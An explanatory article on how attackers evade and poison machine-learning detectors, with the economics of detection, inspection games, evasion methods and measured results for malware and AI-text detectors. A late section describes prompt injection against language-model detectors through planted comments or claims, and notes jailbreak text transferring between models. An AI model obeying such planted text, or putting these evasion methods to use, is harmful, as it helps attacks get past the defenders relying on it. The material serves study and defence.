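# Adversarial evasion of machine-learning detectors and the economics of investing in detection

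## What a detector does and how its value is calculated

A machine-learning detector is a program that scores each event or file by how closely it resembles an attack and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Banks run detectors on card payments, mail providers on incoming messages, and companies on network traffic and the programs their staff open. Newer detectors check for synthetic images, video and speech. Nearly all detectors face opponents, such as fraudsters, spammers and intruders, who can find out that a detector is there and change what they do to avoid being flagged.

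That makes a detector's value hard to estimate. A defender can measure how often the detector catches attacks today, but next month's attackers may behave differently because the defender bought it. Economists and computer scientists study this problem using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models build on a simpler calculation, which assumes that attackers don't change their behavior.

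### From features to an alarm

A detector works on features, which are numbers that describe an event. For an email, they might be the number of links and the age of the sender's domain; for a card payment, they might be the amount and the distance from the last purchase. Engineers gather past events, label each one harmless or malicious, and fit a model that separates the two groups. With a single feature, the model can be just a threshold. *Network Economics*, a university lecture course (Loiseau, 2016), starts with this case, classifying a new event as malicious if its value is above the threshold and harmless if it is below. With many features, a method such as logistic regression combines them into one score, and the detector applies the threshold to that score.

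Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), sorted intrusion detection systems into two families. Signature detection looks for behaviour that has already been described as bad. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. Signature detection does poorly on attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection can catch some of those, but it also flags a good deal of unusual but innocent behaviour. A model trained on labelled attacks is closer to signature detection because what it detects depends on the attacks its makers collected, though it often also detects variants that resemble them.

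### Two kinds of error

The scores of harmless and malicious events overlap, so any threshold the defender chooses will misclassify some events. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm; the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. Because harmless events usually far outnumber attacks, even a small false alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

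Lowering a detector's threshold makes it flag more attacks but also more harmless events. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both rates are one. A defender could get anywhere on the diagonal between these two points by flagging events at random with a fixed probability, so a detector is useful only to the extent that its curve rises above the diagonal. Axelsson adds that a defender who chooses at random between two thresholds for each event can reach any point on the straight line between their results. If the curve dips below such a line, the defender can do better by mixing the two thresholds this way.

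A detector's ROC curve depends on the events used to measure it, so the curve changes when the attacks change. Axelsson reviewed an early evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation records a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, and runs a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks. It also raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. So 99 of the day's 10,098 alarms, or 0.98%, are real.

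Bayes' theorem gives the general result. If π is the base rate (the share of all events that are attacks), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the example, harmless events outnumber attacks by 9,999 to one, so a 1% error rate on harmless events produces far more false alarms than a 99% detection rate produces correct ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with the same numbers in a medical setting. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

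Raising the detection rate barely changes this figure. A detector that caught all 100 attacks, with the same false alarm rate, would lift the share of real alarms from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 would lift it to about 50%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching about ten records. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, only two-thirds of alarms would be real even if the detector missed nothing. At one in 1,000, the share would be around 2%. Axelsson calls these inputs subjective, but the pattern holds even when they change a lot.

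Axelsson knew of no experiments on how the security staff who review alarms cope with false ones, and turned to research on the control rooms of power stations, mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. In the example, 99% of the alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is very informative, however, because only one of the 989,902 events that raise no alarm is an attack.

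### What the detector is worth

None of this makes the detector a bad buy. For attackers who do not adapt, its value is the losses it avoids, minus the cost of handling its alarms, minus the cost of running it:

$$V = S\,dA - c\,(dA + fH) - K$$

Here A is the number of attacks a day, H is the number of harmless events a day, S is the loss avoided for each attack caught, c is the cost of investigating one alarm, and K is the daily running cost, such as licences, computing and retraining. Suppose catching an attack saves 10,000 dollars and an investigation costs 20 dollars. The 99 attacks caught save 990,000 dollars a day. Investigating the 10,098 alarms costs 201,960 dollars, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. That leaves 788,040 dollars a day before running costs.

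The detector is valuable even though most of its alarms are false, because an investigation costs far less than an attack. Investigating an alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is real exceeds c/S, here 0.2%, and the average alarm in the example is almost five times as likely as that to be real. A stricter threshold can still be better. Suppose it would lower the detection rate to 90% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%. Daily savings would fall to 900,000 dollars, but the roughly 1,090 remaining alarms would cost only 21,798 dollars to investigate, so the detector's daily value would rise by 90,162 dollars to 878,202. The defender would gain despite missing nine more attacks a day, because only about one in a thousand of the eliminated alarms was real. The best threshold is the one at which the least suspicious events that still raise an alarm have exactly a 0.2% chance of being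 attacks.

The detector's value also depends heavily on the number of attacks. At the original threshold, false alarms cost about 200,000 dollars a day whatever the attackers do, so with fewer than about 20 attacks a day the detector would lose money even if it were free to run.

The formula assumes that there are enough investigators to open every alarm, and that an investigator who opens a real one recognises the attack and stops it in time. If each alarm takes ten minutes, 10,098 alarms take 1,683 hours, or a full working day for about 210 people. A team that could open only half of the alarms, picked at random, would achieve half the savings.

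Loiseau defines the defender's payoff with much the same parts. With some probability an event comes from an attacker, and the defender then loses what the attacker gains, less a fixed amount if the detector catches the attack. Otherwise the event is harmless, and the defender loses something for any false alarm. The important difference is that Loiseau's attacker chooses the attack, so the defender's loss depends on that choice.

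### Evasion and poisoning

Attackers can target a detector during training or once it is in use. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the resulting model is faulty. In evasion, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an attack so that the detector lets it through but the attack still works. NIST, the US standards institute, maintains an official taxonomy of such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). For models that classify or predict, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy, according to the OECD's summary.

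An experiment by Rubinstein and colleagues, summarised by Loiseau, shows how poisoning a detector's training data can help later attacks escape detection. The detector looked for floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline, and it missed 3.67% of attacks when trained on clean data. When the attacker injected extra traffic during training, amounting to 10% of the total, the share missed rose to 10% if the attacker knew nothing about the network, 28% if they could observe the link under attack, and 40% if they could observe the whole network.

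Axelsson had anticipated both poisoning and evasion. An attacker might poison an anomaly detector by gradually teaching it that illegitimate activity is normal. Vendors cannot keep signatures secret once they sell them, so the more capable intruders will vary their techniques to evade them. Evasion requires less of the attacker, who needs to control the attack but not the defender's training data.

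### The inspection game

Game theorists were studying a similar contest long before machine learning. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone with a reason to break a rule is complying. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the uses. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, also treat data checking as a game because a violator can manipulate the data to conceal the violation.

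The textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (Rasmusen, 2005) uses a small example to introduce the concepts that the models of detection need. A tax office decides whether to audit a return, and a taxpayer decides whether to cheat. Preventing or catching cheating is worth 4 to the office. Obeying the law costs the taxpayer 1. Rasmusen leaves the audit cost and the fine unspecified. If an audit costs 1 and the fine is 5, the payoffs are as follows, with the office's listed first.

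| | Violator cheats | Violator obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector audits** | 3, −5 | 3, −1 |
| **Inspector trusts** | 0, 0 | 4, −1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the violator cheats, the inspector's best response is to audit, which yields 3 instead of 0. If the violator obeys, the inspector's best response is to trust, which yields 4 instead of 3. The violator's best response is to obey if the inspector audits and to cheat if the inspector trusts. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching.

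The game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent, because a player who strictly preferred one action would stop mixing. The inspector is indifferent when the violator cheats a quarter of the time, since trusting then brings 4 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3, which is what auditing always brings. The violator is indifferent when the inspector audits one return in five, since cheating then costs a fifth of the fine on average, or 1, the same as obeying. In equilibrium the inspector gets an average of 3 and the violator −1.

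In equilibrium, the violator's cheating rate and the inspector's audit rate each depend on the other player's payoffs. Doubling the fine to 10 would halve the auditing, to one return in ten, and leave the cheating rate at a quarter. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, credit this argument about penalties to Tsebelis, who applied it to crime. The argument fails if the inspector keeps the fines. Kolokoltsov and colleagues solve that version, in which a bigger fine makes inspection more attractive and violation rarer. Loiseau finds the same dependence in a simple model of intrusion detection, where the probability of an attack rises with the defender's cost of monitoring when there is no attack.

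In Rasmusen's model an audit always exposes a cheat, but real detectors miss some. In the game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, an inspection catches a violator only with some probability, and the equilibrium frequencies of violation and inspection are both inversely proportional to that probability. Halving it doubles both frequencies, as long as inspecting a known violator is still worth the cost and the expected fine still exceeds the expected gain. A lower detection rate therefore hurts the inspector both because each inspection is more likely to miss a violation and because violations become more frequent.

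So far, neither player sees the other's choice before moving. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first, and a follower sees the commitment and responds. Suppose the tax office publicly commits to auditing every return. The taxpayer obeys and the office gets 3, no more than before. If the office instead commits to auditing a random fifth of returns, cheating and obeying leave the taxpayer equally well off. The taxpayer obeys, and the office gets 4 minus a fifth of the cost of an audit, or 3.8.

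Von Stengel argues that an indifferent taxpayer will obey because the inspector could otherwise commit to an audit probability slightly above one fifth, which would make obeying strictly better at almost no extra cost. In a general two-by-two version, von Stengel proves that the inspector commits to the same inspection probability as in the simultaneous game and still earns more, while the violator's payoff does not change. This result depends on the commitment, because once the taxpayer is obeying, each audit wastes money and the inspector would like to skip it. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector tie the decision to a verifiable random device, like a roulette wheel.

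A detector is a similar commitment. The defender trains it, fixes a threshold and leaves it running on every event, and attackers can then study what gets through. Models of detection therefore often make the defender the leader.

### Why attackers who adapt break the calculation

The value formula takes the number of attacks, the detection rate and the saving per attack as given, but all three depend partly on the detector once attackers respond to it.

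The 99% in the example was measured on past attacks. Loiseau traces the difficulty to the assumption in standard learning methods that the training examples and those the model meets later are drawn independently from the same distribution. In security, an opponent produces the malicious examples in reaction to the model. A defender who multiplies next year's attacks by last year's detection rate is therefore applying that rate to attacks made partly in response to the detector.

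Evasion reduces the 990,000 dollars of savings, but false alarms still cost about 200,000 dollars a day because harmless events come mostly from customers and staff with no reason to evade detection. The formula can also understate the detector's value. Some attackers may give up, and the formula counts this deterrence as worth nothing because an attack that nobody attempts raises no alarm. Attackers who continue may switch to attacks that do more or less damage, which changes the saving from each one caught.

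In Loiseau's example of a purchase where this matters, a defender who classifies events on one feature is considering a second sensor, which would add another feature. Without that sensor, the attacker uses full strength on the unmonitored feature. If the defender installs it and the attacker does not know, the attacker still uses full strength, which the detector now takes into account. If the attacker does know, the attacker adjusts that strength. The sensor is worth at most the difference between the defender's payoffs with it and without it. The formula for attackers who do not adapt gives the sensor's value if they never learn of it, so that value holds only until they do.

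## How attackers get past a detector

An attacker can get almost any attack past a detector by weakening the attack enough. A fraudster who charges one dollar to a stolen card will rarely set off an alarm, but will hardly profit either. The attacker therefore wants a version that passes and keeps as much of the attack's value as possible. How much they can keep depends on what they know about the detector and which changes they can make without ruining the attack.

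### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let x be the features of the attack as originally planned, x′ the features of an altered version, s the detector's score and T its threshold. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{x'} \ \text{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x') \le T \ \text{ and } \ x' \in W(x)$$

where W(x) is the set of versions that still work. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the lowest cost at which anything passes the minimal adversarial cost. It includes lost effect as well as effort. A reworded spam message may sell less, and a fraudster who forgoes some purchases to avoid attention earns less.

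Suppose a bank scores card payments by adding 2 points for every 100 dollars spent and 1 point for every 100 kilometres from the cardholder's last purchase, and it blocks payments that score above 20. A fraudster wants to spend 900 dollars at a shop 600 kilometres from that last purchase. The payment scores 18 + 6 = 24, so the fraudster has to lower the score by 4 points. Spending 100 dollars less costs the fraudster 100 dollars. Moving the purchase 100 kilometres closer costs, say, 30 dollars in payments to an accomplice.

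| Change | Points lost | Cost to the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 200 dollars less | 4 | 200 dollars |
| Buy 400 kilometres closer | 4 | 120 dollars |
| Spend 100 dollars less and buy 200 kilometres closer | 4 | 160 dollars |
| Spend 50 dollars less and buy 300 kilometres closer | 4 | 140 dollars |

Lowering the score by one point costs the fraudster 50 dollars if he changes the amount and 30 dollars if he changes the distance, so he does best to change only the distance. Lowd and Meek show that for any linear score, when each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change, the cheapest evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. But the attack must still work, which can rule this evasion out. If the accomplice can get only 300 kilometres closer, the fraudster has to use the last row of the table and pay 140 dollars.

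The best change also depends on how the attacker measures cost. Research on images usually limits the size of a change instead of pricing it. Suppose 100 dollars and 100 kilometres count as equally large steps, and the fraudster wants the shortest straight-line move that lowers the score by 4 points. That move is to spend 160 dollars less and buy 80 kilometres closer. The score falls fastest when the two changes are in the same two-to-one ratio as their weights.

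If an attack only just gets past a detector, the defender can catch it by moving the threshold slightly. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes an attacker who sets a maximum amount of change and looks for the lowest score within that limit, rather than the smallest change that passes.

### Following the gradient

An attacker may know the detector's features, its training data, the type of model, the trained model itself, or only how it responds to examples. An attacker who has the trained model can compute the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. The attacker changes the features slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, moves them back into the permitted range if they have left it, and repeats.

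Biggio and colleagues tried the method on malicious-PDF detectors that used counts of certain keywords as features. Against a linear detector, whose gradient is the same everywhere, the method usually raised one keyword's count to the cap, then moved on to the keyword with the next highest weight.

With other models, the gradient changes from place to place and can mislead the search. In the PDF experiment, the neural networks' scores were almost flat far from the threshold, so the search had almost no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. This made the networks seem much harder to evade at first. When Biggio and colleagues changed the search to also move files towards harmless examples, the files evaded the networks far more often. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

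Some detectors, such as those built from decision trees, have no usable gradient. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) trained a smooth model to imitate such a detector and followed that model's gradient instead.

Few real attackers have the full model, but researchers often assume they do. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption so that a defence's apparent strength does not depend on secrets that may leak.

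### Searching by queries

An attacker who cannot see the model may still be able to test it. A spammer, for example, can open an account with a mail provider, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Most models can produce a score, but deployed detectors often reveal only whether an input was above the threshold, as *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. With a score, the attacker can tell whether each small change helped, while a yes-or-no answer is informative mainly when the input is already near the threshold.

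Lowd and Meek asked how many yes-or-no answers an attacker needs from a detector to find an evasion that is nearly as good for the attacker as the best one. Earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek's attacker knows the features and how good each possible evasion would be for them, and starts with one example that the detector flags and one that it passes.

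For linear detectors with continuous features, they proved that the attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimal cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. The fraudster in the example would look for a payment right at the threshold, then test how far each feature can change before the detector's answer flips, and find that 50 dollars matter as much as 100 kilometres. The fraudster never learns the bank's points, but this ratio is enough to decide which feature to change.

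Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in an email, are harder. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek's method starts from a message that passes and makes it more like the spam that the attacker wants to send. It undoes any unnecessary change from that spam and replaces any two changes with one wherever the message still passes. If another passing message needed fewer than half as many changes, one of its changes would help the message pass at least as much as the two least useful changes in the current message. The method could then replace those two with that one, so it would not yet have stopped.

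They tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found a pair of messages to start from. In the other runs, the median evasion changed 11% to 17% more words than the minimum, and the worst changed 50% more. When the attacker could add or disguise any of 23,000 dictionary words, the median search took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With a list of only 1,000 words, it took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, and the evasions were about as close to the minimum. The filters were unusually strict, flagging 10% of legitimate mail. Evading a filter with a higher threshold would have required changing fewer words.

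*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to detectors whose flagged region or passed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear detectors and many anomaly detectors, such as those that pass everything within a certain distance of a typical event.

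Lowd and Meek's attacker first estimates the detector's weights, in effect copying it. Nelson and colleagues show that this step is unnecessary, which matters because mapping a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries. Suppose that the flagged region is convex and that costs add up across features. The changes within a given total cost then form a diamond around the intended attack, with two corners for each feature, one where the whole total goes to raising it and one where it goes to lowering it. If the detector flags every corner, convexity implies that it flags the whole diamond, so evasion must cost more than that total. If a corner passes, the attacker has found an evasion at that cost. Either result narrows the range that contains the minimum cost, and the attacker tries a new total within it.

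With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries. An attacker who knows the minimal cost to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to get within 10% of it needs seven rounds, or at most 14,000 queries. A refined version of the search needs fewer queries when there are many rounds.

How the attacker measures changes to an input matters as much as the detector. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the attacker uses straight-line distance and the flagged region is convex, the number of queries needed to get within any fixed percentage of the smallest change that evades detection can grow exponentially with the number of features. This is because a modest set of test points can no longer rule out everything within a given distance. If the region the detector passes is the convex one, a randomised search remains efficient for straight-line distance too.

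Some detectors take more queries to evade than others. A nearest-neighbour model gives each event the label of the most similar training example. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* proves that, in a simple two-dimensional setting, the number of queries needed to attack such a model is proportional to the number of training examples. The paper also suggests that linear models and neural networks may be much less secure against attackers who can make only a few queries.

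All these counts are for a detector that stays the same while the attacker probes it. Nelson and colleagues also leave out the risk that the defender notices the queries, although they note that test messages close to the intended attack make the attacker's purpose easier to infer.

### Building the attack on a substitute

An attacker who can neither see nor query the detector can train a substitute on similar data, find an input that evades it, and hope that the evasion transfers, meaning that it also works against the real detector. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on just 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector was trained on, and evaded the real detector only slightly less often than with full knowledge of it. They labelled those files with the real detector's answers, which requires querying it, but the correct labels gave similar results.

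Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer by comparing the gradients of the two models. Applied to scores, their approximation for a change of straight-line length r, made in the direction that lowers the substitute's score fastest, is

$$\text{fall in the real score} \approx r \, \lVert \nabla s \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here ∇s is the gradient of the real detector's score and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the substitute is as useful as the real model. If the gradients are at right angles, the change has no effect on the real detector's score.

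A substitute can be quite wrong and still be useful. Suppose the fraudster's substitute swaps the bank's weights, giving 1 point for every 100 dollars and 2 for every 100 kilometres. The cosine between the two models' gradients is then 0.8, so the fraudster gets 80% of the best possible fall in the score for a change of any given size, and can make up the difference with a change 25% larger. Models trained to separate the same fraud from the same honest payments will tend at least to score the same features as suspicious, so their gradients will often point in broadly similar directions.

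The formula also shows that a detector with a steep gradient is easier to evade, whatever the substitute, because a small change to the input moves its score a long way. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models of a given type tend to have smaller gradients and to be harder to evade. Simpler models also tend to make better substitutes. A complex substitute's score can vary considerably with the examples used to train it, so an attack may exploit a dip in the score that the real detector does not share. Attackers can improve their chances by pushing the substitute's score well below its threshold, which leaves a margin for differences between the models.

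Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much shared features help an attack built on one detector fool another. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, using six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (the general training a network gets before it learns its specific task) and five sets of training images. They then tested attacks built on each detector against all the others. With a standard suite of attacks, sharing a network design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, sharing pretraining by 9 and sharing training data by 3. With a method that looks for changes that survive small rotations and shifts of the image, sharing pretraining raised it by 21 points, sharing training data by 19 and sharing a network design by 13.

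Keeping a detector secret protects it less if the defender built it from public parts. Many developers start from the same few pretrained networks, and an attacker can use those networks to build a substitute detector and develop attacks on it. In tests by Mamede and colleagues, an attack built on one arbitrary substitute usually failed, but for most images at least one of the many substitutes produced an attack that worked. They trained each detector only once, and many of the detectors did poorly on kinds of manipulation they had not been trained on, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to stronger products.

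Hardening models can also give them shared weaknesses. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), image models trained on evasive samples come to rely on the same meaningful regions of a picture, so an attack that succeeds against one transfers readily to another.

### Attacks that must still work

So far we have assumed that the attacker can set each feature independently. That is nearly true of images, where the features are pixels. A malware detector, however, uses features extracted from a file, so the attacker has to produce a file that has the desired features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of possible feature values the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. An evasion in feature space is a list of feature values, and there may be no working program that has them.

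They sort the restrictions on real attacks into four kinds. First, the attacker can make only certain changes. Biggio and colleagues, for example, could easily add objects to a PDF, but removing one risked corrupting the file, so their attack could only raise keyword counts. Second, the altered object must keep its function. Third, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, it must survive any processing before it reaches the detector, such as compressing an image or stripping unused code from a program. One earlier attack on Android malware detectors added permissions to the file where an app lists those it wants, and a defender could undo it by deleting permissions the app never used.

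Meeting these restrictions changes other features too. Code inserted to add one harmless-looking feature needs valid inputs and supporting libraries, which have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker usually can't calculate their effect in advance, so he has to search by altering real files, extracting their features and checking the new scores.

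Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attacker can evade a detector with a real object, such as a malware file, only if a change to the object's feature values that respects the same restrictions would also evade it. A defender who could rule out every such change would be safe. Finding such a change does not prove that the detector is vulnerable, unless the attacker can also produce a working object with any permitted combination of features. Tests that only change feature values can therefore overstate the danger to detectors of malware or network intrusions.

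It is hard to tell whether an altered program still works. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so researchers run tests instead. Dautartas and colleagues stress that an altered file may be valid but fail to run, or run but no longer do any harm. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes a test for this, in which researchers open each altered PDF in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) to see whether it is still malicious.

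Detectors that monitor programs as they run are a further difficulty for attackers, because the same program can behave differently each time. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) found that a change designed around one run might not work on the next. They recorded several runs and designed the change around the longest one or several at once. Even so, only 89% of their altered programs kept their original behaviour. The other 11% are failures for the attacker that a test in feature space would miss.

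Attackers can change messages and network traffic only in ways that keep the attack working. A phishing email needs a link or a request that the victim can act on, even if that link or request looks suspicious. An attack on a server must contain the data that exploits the server's flaw, in a form the server accepts.

### Imitating normal behaviour

In a mimicry attack, the attacker disguises malicious activity as harmless. The idea is older than most machine-learning detectors. In 2002 Wagner and Soto studied intrusion detection systems that monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Digregorio and colleagues recount that an attacker could add calls that had no effect or replace some with equivalents until the sequence looked normal.

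Mimicry and plain evasion can produce very different results. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a 3 until a model classified it as a 7. Plain evasion, which only lowered the model's score, produced an image that barely resembled a 7. Mimicry, which also rewarded similarity to real 7s, produced one that looked like a mixture of the two digits. The first image exploited a region where the model had few training examples and its score was unreliable. Such regions are risky for an attacker who has only a substitute model, since the real detector may score them differently. Mimicry moves the attack toward regions where both models had plenty of harmless training examples and are more likely to give similar scores.

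However, imitation usually takes more changes. Adding the mimicry term made evasion of linear PDF detectors less successful for a given number of changes, but it helped against neural networks because it gave the attack a direction where the detector's score was flat.

The more serious drawback of evasion for the attacker is that the attack achieves less. Suppose the cardholder in the earlier example usually spends about 60 dollars within 20 kilometres of the last purchase. A fraudster who imitated this fully, assuming the accomplice could get that close, would pay 174 dollars to move the purchase and gain 60, losing 114 dollars. The cheapest evasion left a profit of 780 dollars. Biggio and colleagues suggest fitting the detector more tightly around legitimate behaviour, which forces attackers to imitate it more closely, though they expect this to raise the false alarm rate.

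Mimicry is much easier when the detector's features have little to do with the harm. Dautartas and colleagues studied a detector based on which operating system functions a Windows program lists as imports. Their method finds the kind of harmless software that a piece of malware already resembles most, such as office or security tools, and adds imports typical of that kind. The malware's own code doesn't change, so in principle the attack works as well as before. By contrast, a fraudster who lowers the amount of a payment to make it look normal gets less money.

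### Detectors that read the attacker's text

Some newer detectors give an email, a web page or a program's source code to a large language model and ask whether it is malicious. The model can take meaning into account, so replacing a suspicious word with a synonym may work less well than it would against a filter that counts words. But the attacker writes the text the model reads and can tailor it to the model.

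A conventional filter turns a message into numbers and applies fixed weights to them to compute a score. A sentence claiming that the security team has approved the message affects that score only through features such as its words. A language model may treat the same sentence as evidence that the message is safe. It may also follow instructions that the attacker has put in the message, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. This can happen because the model receives the defender's instructions and the attacker's text as one sequence of words and has been trained to follow instructions written in ordinary language. Developers can mark where the untrusted text begins and train the model to obey only what comes before it, but this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

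The attacker still wants to change the verdict with as little effort as possible while keeping the attack working, but the range of easy changes is different. Comments in source code, for instance, do nothing when the program runs, but they are part of the input to a model that reads the source code. The attacker can add such text without weakening the attack and without knowing which features the model has learned. Preprocessing can remove some of this text but may also discard evidence that the detector needs. The need to look plausible is a stronger limit, because text openly written to persuade a detector looks odd to any person who sees it and may itself be a sign of an attack.

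The same three levels of knowledge apply to attacks on text. An attacker with the full model can use its gradient to choose among words, although words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts. One who can query the detector can try different phrasings, and one who can't may practise on another language model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites work by Zou and colleagues showing that text designed to make one language model ignore its safety training can work on others. It also reports that attacks directly on a model's internal representations do not transfer between language models, though an outsider could not carry out such attacks anyway. The evidence on text is indirect, because getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question is a different task from getting an attack past a detector. But it gives defenders little reason to assume that keeping their choice of language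 model secret will protect them.

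## How far detection falls when attackers adapt

Researchers measure evasion by running a detector on a set of attacks, altering the attacks and running it again. The drop in the detection rate ranges from almost none to almost total. The range is wide partly because experiments differ in how much knowledge they give attackers and in how carefully, if at all, they check that the altered attacks still work.

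### Malware

Dautartas and colleagues, whose attack adds imports typical of harmless software, collected 3,799 Windows programs, 678 of them malware. Their detector combined four models and relied only on which of 2,713 operating system functions a program imported. It caught 87.5% of the malware before the attack, 75% with five added imports, 30% with 20 and 5% with 50. Twenty is a modest addition, since the average malware file already imported 111 functions.

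Which functions the attacker imported mattered far more than how many. Detection was 87% after the attacker added 20 functions picked at random, and 69% after adding the 20 most common in the chosen kind of harmless software. The attack's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the detection rate after 20 imports, over 20 repetitions with different random starting points.

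Dautartas and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the features and has similar training data but cannot see inside the detector. In the experiment, the attacker also had the detector's scores on the whole training set, roughly 2,700 programs, and used them to train a model that imitated the detector. A real attacker would need that many queries or would have to settle for a less accurate imitation.

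Their small test on commercial products is more informative, because the attack was developed without access to those products. They rebuilt ten malware files with 50 extra imports each and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 49 engines flagged the originals and 22 flagged the altered versions. At least 12 engines still flagged each altered file.

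Detectors that monitor a running program are harder to evade. In the Tarallo experiments, Digregorio and colleagues attacked two neural networks that read the sequence of system functions a program calls. When they had full access to one network and altered only the recorded sequences, adding at most 20% more calls let 97% of the sequences evade detection. The average sequence needed 27 extra calls, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

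Results varied more when the attackers changed the programs themselves and ran them again. The highest pass rate, 99%, comes from only 73 runs, all of programs with very few kinds of call available to add. Across all the programs the attackers could alter with at most 5% more calls, 60% of runs passed when they designed the change around the longest recorded run, and 87% passed when they designed it around several runs. Raising the limit to 120% let them attack more programs, but the pass rates fell to 57% and 65% respectively. Adding more calls made it more likely that differences between runs would push some of the added calls out of place.

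Against a second network that the attacker had never seen, 47% to 63% of runs evaded detection. This network could not reliably recognise even the unaltered malware at the 0.1% false alarm rate that its makers recommended, so Digregorio and colleagues loosened the threshold and accepted false alarm rates of 10% to 33%. For the organisation with a million events a day, a rate of 10% would mean about 100,000 false alarms, which would cost 2 million dollars to investigate. Stopping all 100 attacks would save only 1 million dollars, so the organisation would have switched this detector off even if nobody had tried to evade it.

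### AI-generated text

An attacker who writes text has much more freedom, because the same message can be worded in many ways. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts, had a language model produce three new versions of each, and ran the results through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram caught 86.5% of the AI versions and GPTZero caught 61.6%. After a commercial "humanizer", a service meant to make AI text pass as human, rewrote them, Pangram caught 3.4% and GPTZero caught 3.9%. This attacker knew nothing about either detector and sent them no queries, although the company behind the humanizer may well have.

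Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked this for 11 commercial humanizers. Depending on the tool, the humanizers altered at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Much of this was harmless rewording of phrases in quotation marks. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%, based on about 20 documents per tool. An open model that the researchers ran on government texts kept at least 97% of numbers and names, so rewriting does not have to introduce this many errors. Such errors may matter less to a spammer than to a student submitting a report.

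The tools also differed greatly in how well they evaded detection. On average, seven commercial detectors gave the best tool's output a 96% probability of being human, and the worst tool's output 13%. The worst tool has the same name as the service in the study by Karr and colleagues, where nearly everything passed. The two studies used different texts and detectors, and possibly different versions of the tool, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat either figure as a lasting property of the tool.

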